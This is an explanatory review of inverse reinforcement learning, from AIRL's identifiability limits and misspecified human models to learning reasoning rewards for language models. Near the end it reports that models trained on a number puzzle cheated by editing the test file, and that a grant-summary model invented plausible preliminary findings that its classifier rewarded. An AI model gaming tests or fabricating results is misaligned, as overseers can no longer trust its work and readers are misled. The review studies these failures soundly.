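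Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, seek a similar guarantee for the probability of the expert's traces. In each round, they maximise a simpler function that never exceeds the traces' log-probability and equals it at the current reward. When the simpler function increases, the log-probability therefore rises by at least as much. Even with steady improvement, the method can't distinguish between rewards that make the traces equally probable.

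### Replacing the game with regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) avoids alternating between training a reward and training a policy. Its method, GenPQR, first trains an ordinary classifier to predict the expert's action in each state, which gives log π_E, the log-probability of each action under the expert's policy. This explains the expert's behaviour perfectly, but it is only the advantage, so the user has to supply extra information to find the reward, such as the true reward of one "anchor" action in every state.

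If the anchor action a₀ always has a reward of zero, GenPQR solves

Q(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + γE[Q(s',a₀)]

by repeated regression: it fits Q to the right-hand side, recomputes that side with the new Q, and fits again. The learned reward is Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀).

If we set the reward for pressing button 1 to zero, GenPQR correctly recovers the reward of the earlier expert who finds button 2 harder to press. The Q-values are −3.41 for button 1 and −4.31 for button 2 in both states, so button 2 has a reward of −0.9. The state-only version of AIRL would have learned a preference for state A from this expert. But for the expert who does prefer A, zero is the wrong reward for button 1, and GenPQR would wrongly infer a penalty for effort. To get the right answer, we would have to set the reward for button 1 to 1 in A and 0 in B, which is what we wanted to find out.

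GenPQR replaces AIRL's assumption of a state-only reward with an assumption about known rewards. In return, it allows random dynamics and action-dependent rewards, and can learn from a fixed log without acting in the environment. Each stage is a standard prediction problem that we can check separately.

Errors in the first-stage estimate of log π_E still matter. In the method's error bound, they count at least ten times as much as errors in Q when γ is 0.9, and more if the data covers the anchor action poorly. Rare actions are especially difficult because a small error in a tiny probability produces a large error in its logarithm.

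The researchers compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an older anchor-action method, on a simulated problem where the anchor action's true reward was zero. They gave both methods the same policy estimate from AIRL. With 200 traces and a rare anchor action, GenPQR's rewards had a correlation of 0.66 with the true rewards, compared with 0.46 for DeepPQR's. With 2,500 traces and a more common anchor action, both methods reached 0.73.

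GenPQR can also replace the anchor with the average reward in each state, estimated by regression on a second dataset. In another test, with 20 actions, this dataset recorded states and noisy rewards but not actions. With 5,000 extra traces, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when it used only the anchor.

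## What is the true reward when the experts are people?

Researchers write the true reward for a benchmark, but nobody has written one for a person. To apply AIRL to human traces, we have to assume that people have a true reward and that they act as a soft-optimal expert with that reward would. The second assumption is a *behavioural model*, a rule that gives the policy for each reward.

AIRL returns a reward even if this model is wrong. The classifier's output can still settle at one half everywhere, because that only requires the policy to match what people do, whatever their reasons.

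### Mistakes, missing information and mixed groups

The soft-optimal model allows for random mistakes, but if people keep making the same mistake, the learned reward treats it as something they want. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If we assume that this person knew the opening hours, we have to conclude that they wanted a walk. Likewise, someone who keeps forgetting a password appears to want to reset it.

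The log can also omit something the user knew. On the library site, the soft-optimal user clicked the help link 31% of the time, with a reward of −1 for the help page. Suppose that on one day in four the library puts up a banner asking users to read the help page first, and everyone does. The share of help clicks rises to 48%. If the log doesn't record the banner, the help page's reward has to rise from −1 to about −0.18 to explain the clicks, even though users like the page no better.

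Pooling different users can produce preferences that none of them have. In the earlier two-state environment, suppose half the people prefer A by 1 and the other half prefer B by 1. Each group moves to its preferred state 71.1% of the time. Someone in either state probably prefers that state, so people in the pooled log stay where they are 58.9% of the time. The state-only version of AIRL would give both states the same reward, as if nobody preferred either one. A reward that can depend on the action would include a penalty of 0.36 for changing state.

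Longer traces of each person would help separate the groups. But Steinhardt and Evans point out that most available data consists of short snapshots of many people, so two users who act differently may have different plans or be at different stages of the same plan. Online logs also leave out much of what people are working towards. They may show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam the student wants to pass.

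### Short-sighted users

AIRL assumes exponential discounting, where each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor. Much behavioural research suggests *hyperbolic* discounting describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. People who discount like this can change their minds as something unpleasant gets closer.

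Steinhardt and Evans simulate this with Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. An exponential discounter would start on day 1 or never. They fitted a model that treats Alice as an optimal agent with random noise. After she had waited six days, the model assigned near-certainty to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she finished, the estimate returned only to roughly its starting value, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as noise. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper.

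However, a better model of discounting doesn't always reveal the reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses the example of a gym. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and enjoying the benefits gives 30. Going home at any point gives 0. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

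Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways to handle this conflict. A *resolute* agent keeps to the original plan and exercises. A *naïve* agent joins and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this and never joins. With exponential discounting, all three would behave the same.

Suppose we observe a naïve user who chooses with some randomness, at temperature 1. This user joins 73% of the time and, after joining, exercises 27% of the time. Two very different rewards give exactly these percentages:

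| | Buying | Exercising | Enjoying the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Alternative reward | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Under the alternative reward, the user likes having a membership and gets nothing from exercise. If we plan on the user's behalf with an exponential discount factor of 0.9, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 under the true reward and −1 under the alternative. We therefore can't tell whether to encourage the user to exercise, even with unlimited data and a correct model of how the user discounts. If we wrongly assumed a soft-optimal user with a discount factor of 0.9, we would infer a reward of +0.72 for buying, which has the wrong sign.

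Skalse and Abate prove that, for any true reward, another reward produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with factor γ. The proof requires that every episode end within a fixed number of steps, that at least one action affect the chance of reaching some later state, and that the person's weight for a reward one step away differ from γ. The alternative reward may depend on the action and the next state, so knowing more about the form of the true reward could rule it out.

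### Which errors in the model are harmless?

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens when an algorithm assumes one behavioural model but people follow another. It analyses three common models. Under the *optimal* model, people always choose a best action. Under the *Boltzmann-rational* model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its ordinary Q-value, which includes no entropy bonus. The third model is *maximum causal entropy*, which AIRL uses.

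| Assumed model | Errors that keep the ranking of all policies correct | Errors that keep the best policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Wrong temperature | Any, if people take every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong temperature | No simple description |

The Boltzmann-rational model therefore tolerates many kinds of human error if we only need the best policy. AIRL's model tolerates less, partly because its entropy bonus gives value to having more options, even when they all lead to the same place. Suppose two library pages have the same reward, but one has ten links to the renewal form and the other has one. A user who doesn't care about the number of links visits both pages equally often. Under AIRL's model, the ten links make the first page more attractive by log 10, or about 2.3, so its learned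 reward must be 2.3 lower to explain the equal visits.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the dynamics. Skalse and Abate summarized their early results in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), where they call the finding on discounting somewhat surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor almost arbitrarily. They later measured the error with a distance that, like EPIC, runs from 0 to 1 and ignores harmless differences. However small the mismatch, the distance between the learned and true rewards can reach 0.5, which means the two are almost unrelated.

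Even a tiny mismatch between a person's discount factor and the one we plan with can matter. Suppose the person's is 0.9, and we add 0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s) to their reward, where Φ is 1,000 in one state and 0 elsewhere. This is potential shaping, so it doesn't change the person's behaviour. But if we plan with a discount factor of 0.91, the addition no longer cancels and leaves −0.01Φ(s'), a penalty of 10 for entering that state. Two people whose rewards differ only by this addition would behave identically but need different policies from us.

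This is a worst case, with huge bonuses and penalties that almost cancel. AIRL's restriction to state-only rewards excludes many such cases when the states are linked. In the two-state environment, if we assume a discount factor of 0.99 for a person who uses 0.9, we get a reward difference of 0.91 instead of 1. The theorems show that large errors are possible in the general setting, but they don't imply that a typical error is large.

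Skalse and Abate also show that an arbitrarily small change in a person's behaviour can reverse the learned reward, but the same caution applies here. If someone goes to A 50.1% of the time, we infer a slight preference for A, and at 49.9% we infer a slight preference against it. Skalse and Abate note that their proof uses only rewards this close to indifference, and that requiring the reward to have a minimum size would be a natural way to exclude them.

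### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful, although they also begin with a worst case. When actions are continuous, they can take any dataset and construct a human policy that is almost identical to the assumed model but makes the inferred reward badly wrong. Real people are unlikely to behave like this policy, because it changes the probabilities of only the exact actions recorded, such as a thrust of 0.4137, and not those of neighbouring values.

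Their main theorem excludes such cases. Let θ be the true reward parameters and θ̃ the parameters that we infer by making the traces as probable as possible under the assumed model. Then

E[‖θ̃ − θ‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(human policy ‖ assumed policy)].

The KL divergence measures the mismatch between the two policies under the true reward, averaged over the states that the person visits. The theorem requires the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, to have a curvature of at least c everywhere, for both policies. It also assumes that the data determine the reward parameters uniquely. Roughly, the curvature condition means that raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where this condition fails.

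We can try the bound on the two-state environment. Suppose a person prefers A by 1 and also has a slight habit of pressing the button for A, which raises the share of moves to A from 71.1% to 75%. AIRL would learn a difference of 1.22 from this behaviour. If we know that the difference lies between −2 and 2, c is about 0.085 and the KL divergence is 0.0038, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.30, and the actual error is 0.22.

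The guarantee is weaker when we know only how wrong the model's discount factor is. Hong and colleagues bound the resulting KL divergence by a multiple of that error. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor near 0.9, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of about 7. For comparison, the divergence between always choosing one action and choosing among all four at random is 1.4.

Their experiments gave better results than these constants suggest. In three small grids, the only unknown was the reward for reaching the goal. Simulated people underestimated the 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction, or were too short-sighted. In a Lunar Lander game, the unknown was the position of the landing pad. The error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the error in the model and stayed small when the model was nearly right.

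Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and fitted one policy to all of their traces. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred position became more accurate as the researchers moved the assumed model from a near-optimal pilot towards this human policy. This is encouraging, but the improved models contained the human policy, which we wouldn't have in practice for every possible reward. The reward also had only one unknown number, which left far less room for error than a neural network would.

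### Rewards learned from users' traces

In *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, Li, de Rijke and colleagues (2017) used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to fit separate linear rewards for children and adults from 4,694 visits to an archaeological museum, 1,135 of them by children. The weight for exhibits about death was 0.65 for children and 0.13 for adults, which they attributed to children's curiosity about scary things. But each exhibit has exactly one topic, so adding the same amount to every topic's weight only adds a constant to the reward. Subtracting each group's average topic weight shrinks the gap from 0.51 to 0.15. The study had no true reward against which to check whether the remaining difference is real.

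Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) simulated the users in *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* so that the true reward would be known. Their websites had 64 states and 4 actions, and a quarter of the states gave a reward of 1. They inferred a reward from 15,000 traces, changed the site's transitions to increase that reward, and collected new traces. They repeated this about 100 times, then scored the sites by the average value of a visit under the true reward.

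On sites where each click could lead to any of 32 states, the value rose from 1.50 to 2.45 with the inferred reward and to 4.21 with the true reward, so the inferred reward produced about 35% of the possible gain. The final value was similar, at 2.52, when a fifth of the traces came from users who did the opposite of what they wanted. These tests used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and Li and colleagues used AIRL for a more complex simulated system. They assumed that all users share roughly one reward, which was true in the simulation because they had built it that way.

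*A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2024) dropped this assumption for students using a probability tutor. Before each problem, a student chose whether to study a worked example, solve the problem alone or share the steps with the tutor. The researchers selected 53 traces from students who had learned well. Their method, EM-EDM, alternates between assigning traces to groups and fitting a policy to each group.

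EM-EDM predicted the choices of held-out students, and of students in a later semester, better than four other imitation methods and two policies trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers interpret the groups as students with different rewards. The better predictions show that the students differ, but because the method fits policies, they don't show that the students' rewards differ. Two students who want the same exam result may choose differently because one finds the material harder.

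*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026), a dissertation that extends this work, lets the reward also change during a trace. The data were student traces and three sets of hospital records. Adding traces from less successful people made the learned policies worse unless the method accounted for how good each trace was.

Islam then tested a policy learned from student traces in a real classroom. Students chose how to approach each problem, and the tutor overrode them only when the policy disagreed. They scored higher on the final test than students whose tutor gave no adaptive guidance. After adjustment for earlier scores, they also did better than students whose tutor used a policy trained by reinforcement learning on far more data. This is good evidence that the policy helps students learn, but a test score measures what the school wants, which may not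 be what the students were pursuing.

### A learned reward with an outside reward added

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* applies SC-AIRL, a variant of AIRL, to individual people. In one task, 52 people crossed a simulated road within 30 seconds, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a simulated highway. SC-AIRL mixes policies that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps before relying on an estimate of the remaining reward. After training, another network learns how much weight to give each policy in each state.

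The researchers measured how often each method's most likely action was the one that the person took in held-out episodes:

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| SC-AIRL | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |

Allowing for limited foresight clearly improves predictions of what people do, but behavioral cloning, which copies the policy without learning a reward, predicts even better. On the highway, a simple rule based on the time to a collision did as well as cloning.

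SC-AIRL also trained its policies with a reward from the environment, added to the inferred reward at the end of each episode. For crossing the road, this was up to 100 for success, −10 for running out of time and as low as −100 for a collision. On the highway, it was −50 for a collision. These collision penalties gave the policies a reason to avoid cars beyond what was in the traces, so the learned reward may understate how much people wanted to avoid them.

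Another finding suggests that the learned reward doesn't fully capture what people wanted. SC-AIRL doesn't split f into a reward and a shaping term, so if training converged perfectly, f should equal the log-probabilities of the person's actions. The researchers divided the road task into ten kinds of situation. In six of them, people waited more often than they stepped forward, yet the learned reward favoured stepping forward in all ten. The researchers present this as evidence that the reward is distinct from the policy. The mismatch may also mean that training stopped early or that the added reward shifted the result. The researchers don't treat the learned reward as the true one or reuse it under other dynamics.

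### Checking a reward without a true one

Predicting held-out traces is the easiest check, and most of these studies rely on it. Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which this check can favour the wrong reward. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a few small errors about how the person pursues it could score lower. Prediction also can't distinguish between rewards that lead to the same behaviour, however much data we hold out.

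We can test the learned reward by training a new policy on it from scratch. This catches rewards that worked only alongside the generator policy, as in some of the maze experiments. But with people, it isn't clear what the new policy should do. If the reward is right and the person was naïve about the gym, a good planner will exercise more often than the person did. A mismatch with the traces might therefore mean that the reward is wrong or that the policy has avoided the person's mistakes. A reward that treats the person's mistakes as preferences would reproduce the traces and pass the test.

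Changing the environment is a stronger test if we can also observe people in the new one. The library could move its account link, use the learned reward to predict the new clicks, and compare the predictions with what users do. If the reward had partly encoded the old layout, the predictions would probably be wrong. But a change tests only the parts of the reward that affect the new choices, and people may keep old habits and false beliefs in the new environment. If users keep clicking where the link used to be, even a correct reward may predict their behaviour badly at first.

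We can also ask users what they wanted. The person outside the closed café could tell us they wanted coffee. What we ask matters, though. The foresight study compared its estimates with questionnaires about anxiety and impulsivity, which can support its measure of planning but don't show whether the reward is right. People may misremember their reasons or give the answer that sounds best. Someone who discounts hyperbolically may sincerely want to exercise when joining the gym but sincerely want to go home once there, so we would have to decide which answer the reward should match.

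## Can a reward be learned the same way from written reasoning?

Language models can also learn from expert traces, which here are worked solutions to maths problems. Checking what they learned is easier than with people, because we can look up the answer to each problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) defines the state as the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or part of a word), and the dynamics as adding that token to the text. The language model is the policy because it gives a probability for every possible next token.

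These dynamics are deterministic, as AIRL's recovery theorem requires, but they don't link all the states. A text's only possible predecessor is the same text without its last token, so two texts are linked only if they differ only in their last token.

Restricting the reward to the state doesn't help either, because the text already contains every past action. If we reward each text with the expert's log-probability for its last token, a soft-optimal learner without discounting reproduces the expert's policy exactly, so this state-only reward is the advantage, given one step later. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to predict the expert's tokens, is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. We can therefore read a reward for every token from the fine-tuned model without training a classifier.

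The true reward cannot be recovered exactly, but a learned reward could still be useful if it is higher for sound reasoning than for unsound reasoning.

### Why a plain classifier would reward style

Suppose we train a classifier to separate the expert's solutions from the model's. The expert writes "Therefore" in 90% of its solutions and the model in 10%, whether or not the answer is right. The expert is right 95% of the time and the model 60%. The best classifier's log-odds are then the sum of two parts:

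| Feature of the solution | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Contains "Therefore" | +2.20 |
| Doesn't contain it | −2.20 |
| Right answer | +0.46 |
| Wrong answer | −2.08 |

A wrong solution that contains "Therefore" scores 0.12, while a right solution without it scores −1.74. Adding the word raises the score by 4.39, compared with 2.54 for correcting the answer.

Real texts contain many such clues. In *Style over Substance* (2026), a simple classifier based on word frequencies correctly identified which system wrote a text 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) found in *Right in the Right Way* that a classifier trained on full stories relied heavily on their length, so the length of the model's stories swung widely during training.

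### How Reasoning AIRL labels its examples

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) introduced Reasoning AIRL (R-AIRL), which does not label solutions by who wrote them. The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's solutions that reach the same answer. The negative examples are the model's other solutions and corrupted copies of the expert's. For arithmetic, the corruption flips an operator, changes a number or swaps the final answer with an earlier result. For multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong option.

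In the example above, suppose 60 of 100 model solutions agree with the expert's answers. The word "therefore" then appears in 60% of the positive examples and 10% of the negative ones, so adding it to a solution raises the score by 2.60 instead of 4.39. If we also include one corrupted copy of each expert solution as a negative example, the word appears in 67% of the negatives, and adding it lowers the score by 0.31.

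Fanconi and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with human-written solutions. A small model solved 31% of the problems without the agreement rule and 56% with it. The rule also raised the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47, and adding the corrupted solutions raised it to 0.54. The correlation between reward and formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11 with both changes. The corrupted solutions barely changed the trained model's accuracy, but they made the reward more useful for choosing among several solutions.

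The classifier is a language model that outputs a score for each token instead of predicting the next token. Fanconi and colleagues train it on the last token only, on every fifteenth token, or on every token. The score is log D − log(1 − D), as in AIRL. A token without its own score gets the score of the next token that has one.

To update the policy, R-AIRL samples several solutions to the same question and averages the scores within each. It then makes every token more likely in solutions whose average is above the group's, and less likely in solutions whose average is below it. Even the most detailed reward affects the update only through each solution's average, so it doesn't identify which step the policy should change. Errors in the reward also affect that average.

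### Results in training

The table shows the percentage of held-out questions that each trained model answered correctly in one attempt. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and MedReason uses medical exam questions. The "verifier" column gives results for models trained with a direct check of the answer.

| Task and model | Verifier | SFT | R-AIRL, last token | R-AIRL, every 15th | R-AIRL, every token |
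|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 89.0 | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 83.3 | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 91.6 | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 48.4 | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 57.1 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 |
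| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 82.8 | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 |

R-AIRL beats SFT in seven of the nine settings when the best level of detail is chosen for each. Using only the last-token reward also beats SFT in seven, so the result doesn't depend on choosing the level after seeing the scores. But the large gains are all on GSM8K. Elsewhere, R-AIRL leads by at most 2.5 points, and the 95% confidence intervals are about ±2 points.

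The learned reward can also stop tracking correctness during training. Fanconi and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro and warn that the reward can rise, and the classifier's accuracy fall towards 50%, without a lasting gain in correct answers. This happened more with the more detailed rewards. In AIRL, 50% accuracy marks the ideal end of training, but here it may only mean that the classifier has stopped being useful. Fanconi and colleagues kept the version of each model that answered the most validation questions correctly, so their results don't show how well the method would work if only the learned reward were used to decide when to stop.

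### Choosing answers and locating errors

A learned reward can also improve a model's answers without further training. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per question and kept the one with the highest reward. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The weakest model on GSM8K gained the most, 17.4 points, rising from 38.4% to 55.7%, which was still well below SFT. The strongest version of the same model gained 3.0 points.

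Majority voting, which needs no reward, is a stronger baseline than random choice. With 16 solutions from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, voting added 15.6 points, the last-token reward added 11.3, and voting weighted by the reward added 16.4. With only two solutions, voting can barely help, but the reward added 6.0 points.

To test whether the reward locates errors, the researchers changed one operator or number in each of a set of correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the sharpest fall in the reward. With a score every 15 tokens, this fall was within seven tokens of the error in up to 86.1% of cases, but chance would give about 56%. Scoring every token was more precise. With Llama3.1-8B, the sharpest fall was within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The inserted errors were similar to the corruptions used in training, so naturally occurring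 mistakes may be harder to find.

The training labels help explain why the reward falls at an error. A corrupted solution is identical to the original up to the change, so the classifier is trained on the same opening text with both labels. From that text, it can at best estimate the probability that the solution is a positive example. Its score therefore predicts success, which makes it more like the shaping term h in AIRL than the reward term g. A sharp fall in the score marks the step where the solution went wrong.

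### What remains of AIRL?

R-AIRL keeps AIRL's alternating updates and its formula for the score, but its classifier has no policy probability in the denominator and doesn't separate a reward term from a shaping term. Its labels depend on answers as well as on who wrote the solution. The recovery theorem therefore wouldn't apply even if the states were linked.

Changing the labels also changes what the method learns. AIRL infers an unknown aim from behaviour, while R-AIRL learns to predict whether a solution meets a criterion we chose in advance. For a problem with one right answer, comparing a solution's answer with a correct expert's is the same check a verifier makes. We could use that check directly as the reward, and the verifier column suggests that this works better in all nine settings. I think the learned reward is more useful for new questions, which have no expert answer, and for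 judging partial solutions.

The corrupted solutions give this classifier one advantage over the original. They would still be negative examples if the model eventually agreed with the expert on every question, so the reward wouldn't become flat.

### Other ways to tie the reward to correctness

*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the original method. It keeps the policy's probability in the classifier and treats each reasoning step as an action, but doesn't add a shaping term. The model can serve as its own "expert" because the reference traces are its own solutions that reached the right answer.

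We can work out what this classifier should learn. If all the reference traces come from the current model, a partial solution is more common among them than among the model's solutions in general by exactly the factor by which it raises the chance of success. The ideal training signal is therefore

r̂ = log(chance of success from this step ÷ chance of success at the start).

If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, but 80% of the time after a certain first step, that step gets a reward of log 2, or 0.69. Like R-AIRL's score, this reward is a forecast of success. Jin and colleagues also give a separate reward for right answers. Using both rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on eight benchmarks from 48.9% to 57.5%, a better result than with either reward alone.

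In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) return to guided cost learning, with importance weights on the model's solutions. Their expert data are solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training was unstable until they counted the model's correct solutions as expert data and used only its failed ones as negatives. They also froze the learned reward and trained a new model on it without checking the answers, and the result was comparable to training with a verifier. AIRL's rewards failed this retraining test in one of the maze studies, so passing it is good evidence that the reward is reusable. Wu and colleagues also claim that their method recovers the expert's hidden reward, but higher accuracy doesn't show that, because they had already used correctness to label the model's solutions.

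Damani and colleagues keep the labels unchanged and multiply the classifier's output by the verifier's result, so a wrong answer gets zero reward even if it looks human-written. On a bug-fixing task, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits small, like those of human programmers. Training with the classifier alone also kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy. In a number puzzle where models could cheat by editing the test file, the combined reward reduced cheating to 1%, compared with over 96% after fine-tuning on demonstrations and then training with the verifier alone.

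Another option is to have the classifier judge something other than who wrote the reasoning. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) prompts it to judge whether the reasoning is rigorous and accurate.

### Can a better classifier get past style?

Some methods use no correctness check. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) rewards a student model with the output of a classifier that compares its responses with a teacher's. A follow-up, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), points out that this reward depends on which student responses serve as negatives, and keeps old negatives in the data to stabilise the reward. AIRL has the same problem when f absorbs the ratio between expert and policy visits.

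*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a critic that reasons before comparing an expert answer with a model answer, and can declare a tie. On a number puzzle, the trained model reached 54.4%, compared with 40.7% for SFT and 57.7% for training with a verifier. The gap to the verifier-trained model was wider on harder maths problems, where the scores were 57.5% and 66.2%. Removing the critic's reasoning lowered a smaller model's accuracy on those problems from 41.3% to 35.9%, perhaps because a critic that can't work through a problem has to rely more on how the answers look.

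Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that a plain classifier can work in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. Their classifier receives only the question and the final answer, and estimates whether the answer came from the reference set. They argue that style clues stop helping the classifier as the model learns to match the reference style. In the earlier example, once the model also writes "Therefore" in 90% of its solutions, the word adds nothing to the score, and only the difference in correctness remains.

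This depends on a classifier that can detect the remaining difference. On multiplying four-digit numbers, training reached 94.9% accuracy with a 4-billion-parameter classifier, 86.1% with a 0.6-billion-parameter one, and 93.8% with a verifier. On a coding version of the number puzzle, it took a 32-billion-parameter classifier and 4,000 training steps to overtake the verifier. This may explain why Damani and colleagues got little from the classifier alone on a similar task, where it was the same size as the model it trained.

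Numbers and short expressions leave little room for style, so Bou and colleagues also had their model write summaries of medical research grants from the titles alone. Biomedical experts mistook the model's summary for the real one in 55% of paired comparisons. The summaries often cited preliminary findings, which the model had to invent because it had no results to report. The classifier had no results to check them against either, so it could only reward findings for being plausible, whether or not they were true.
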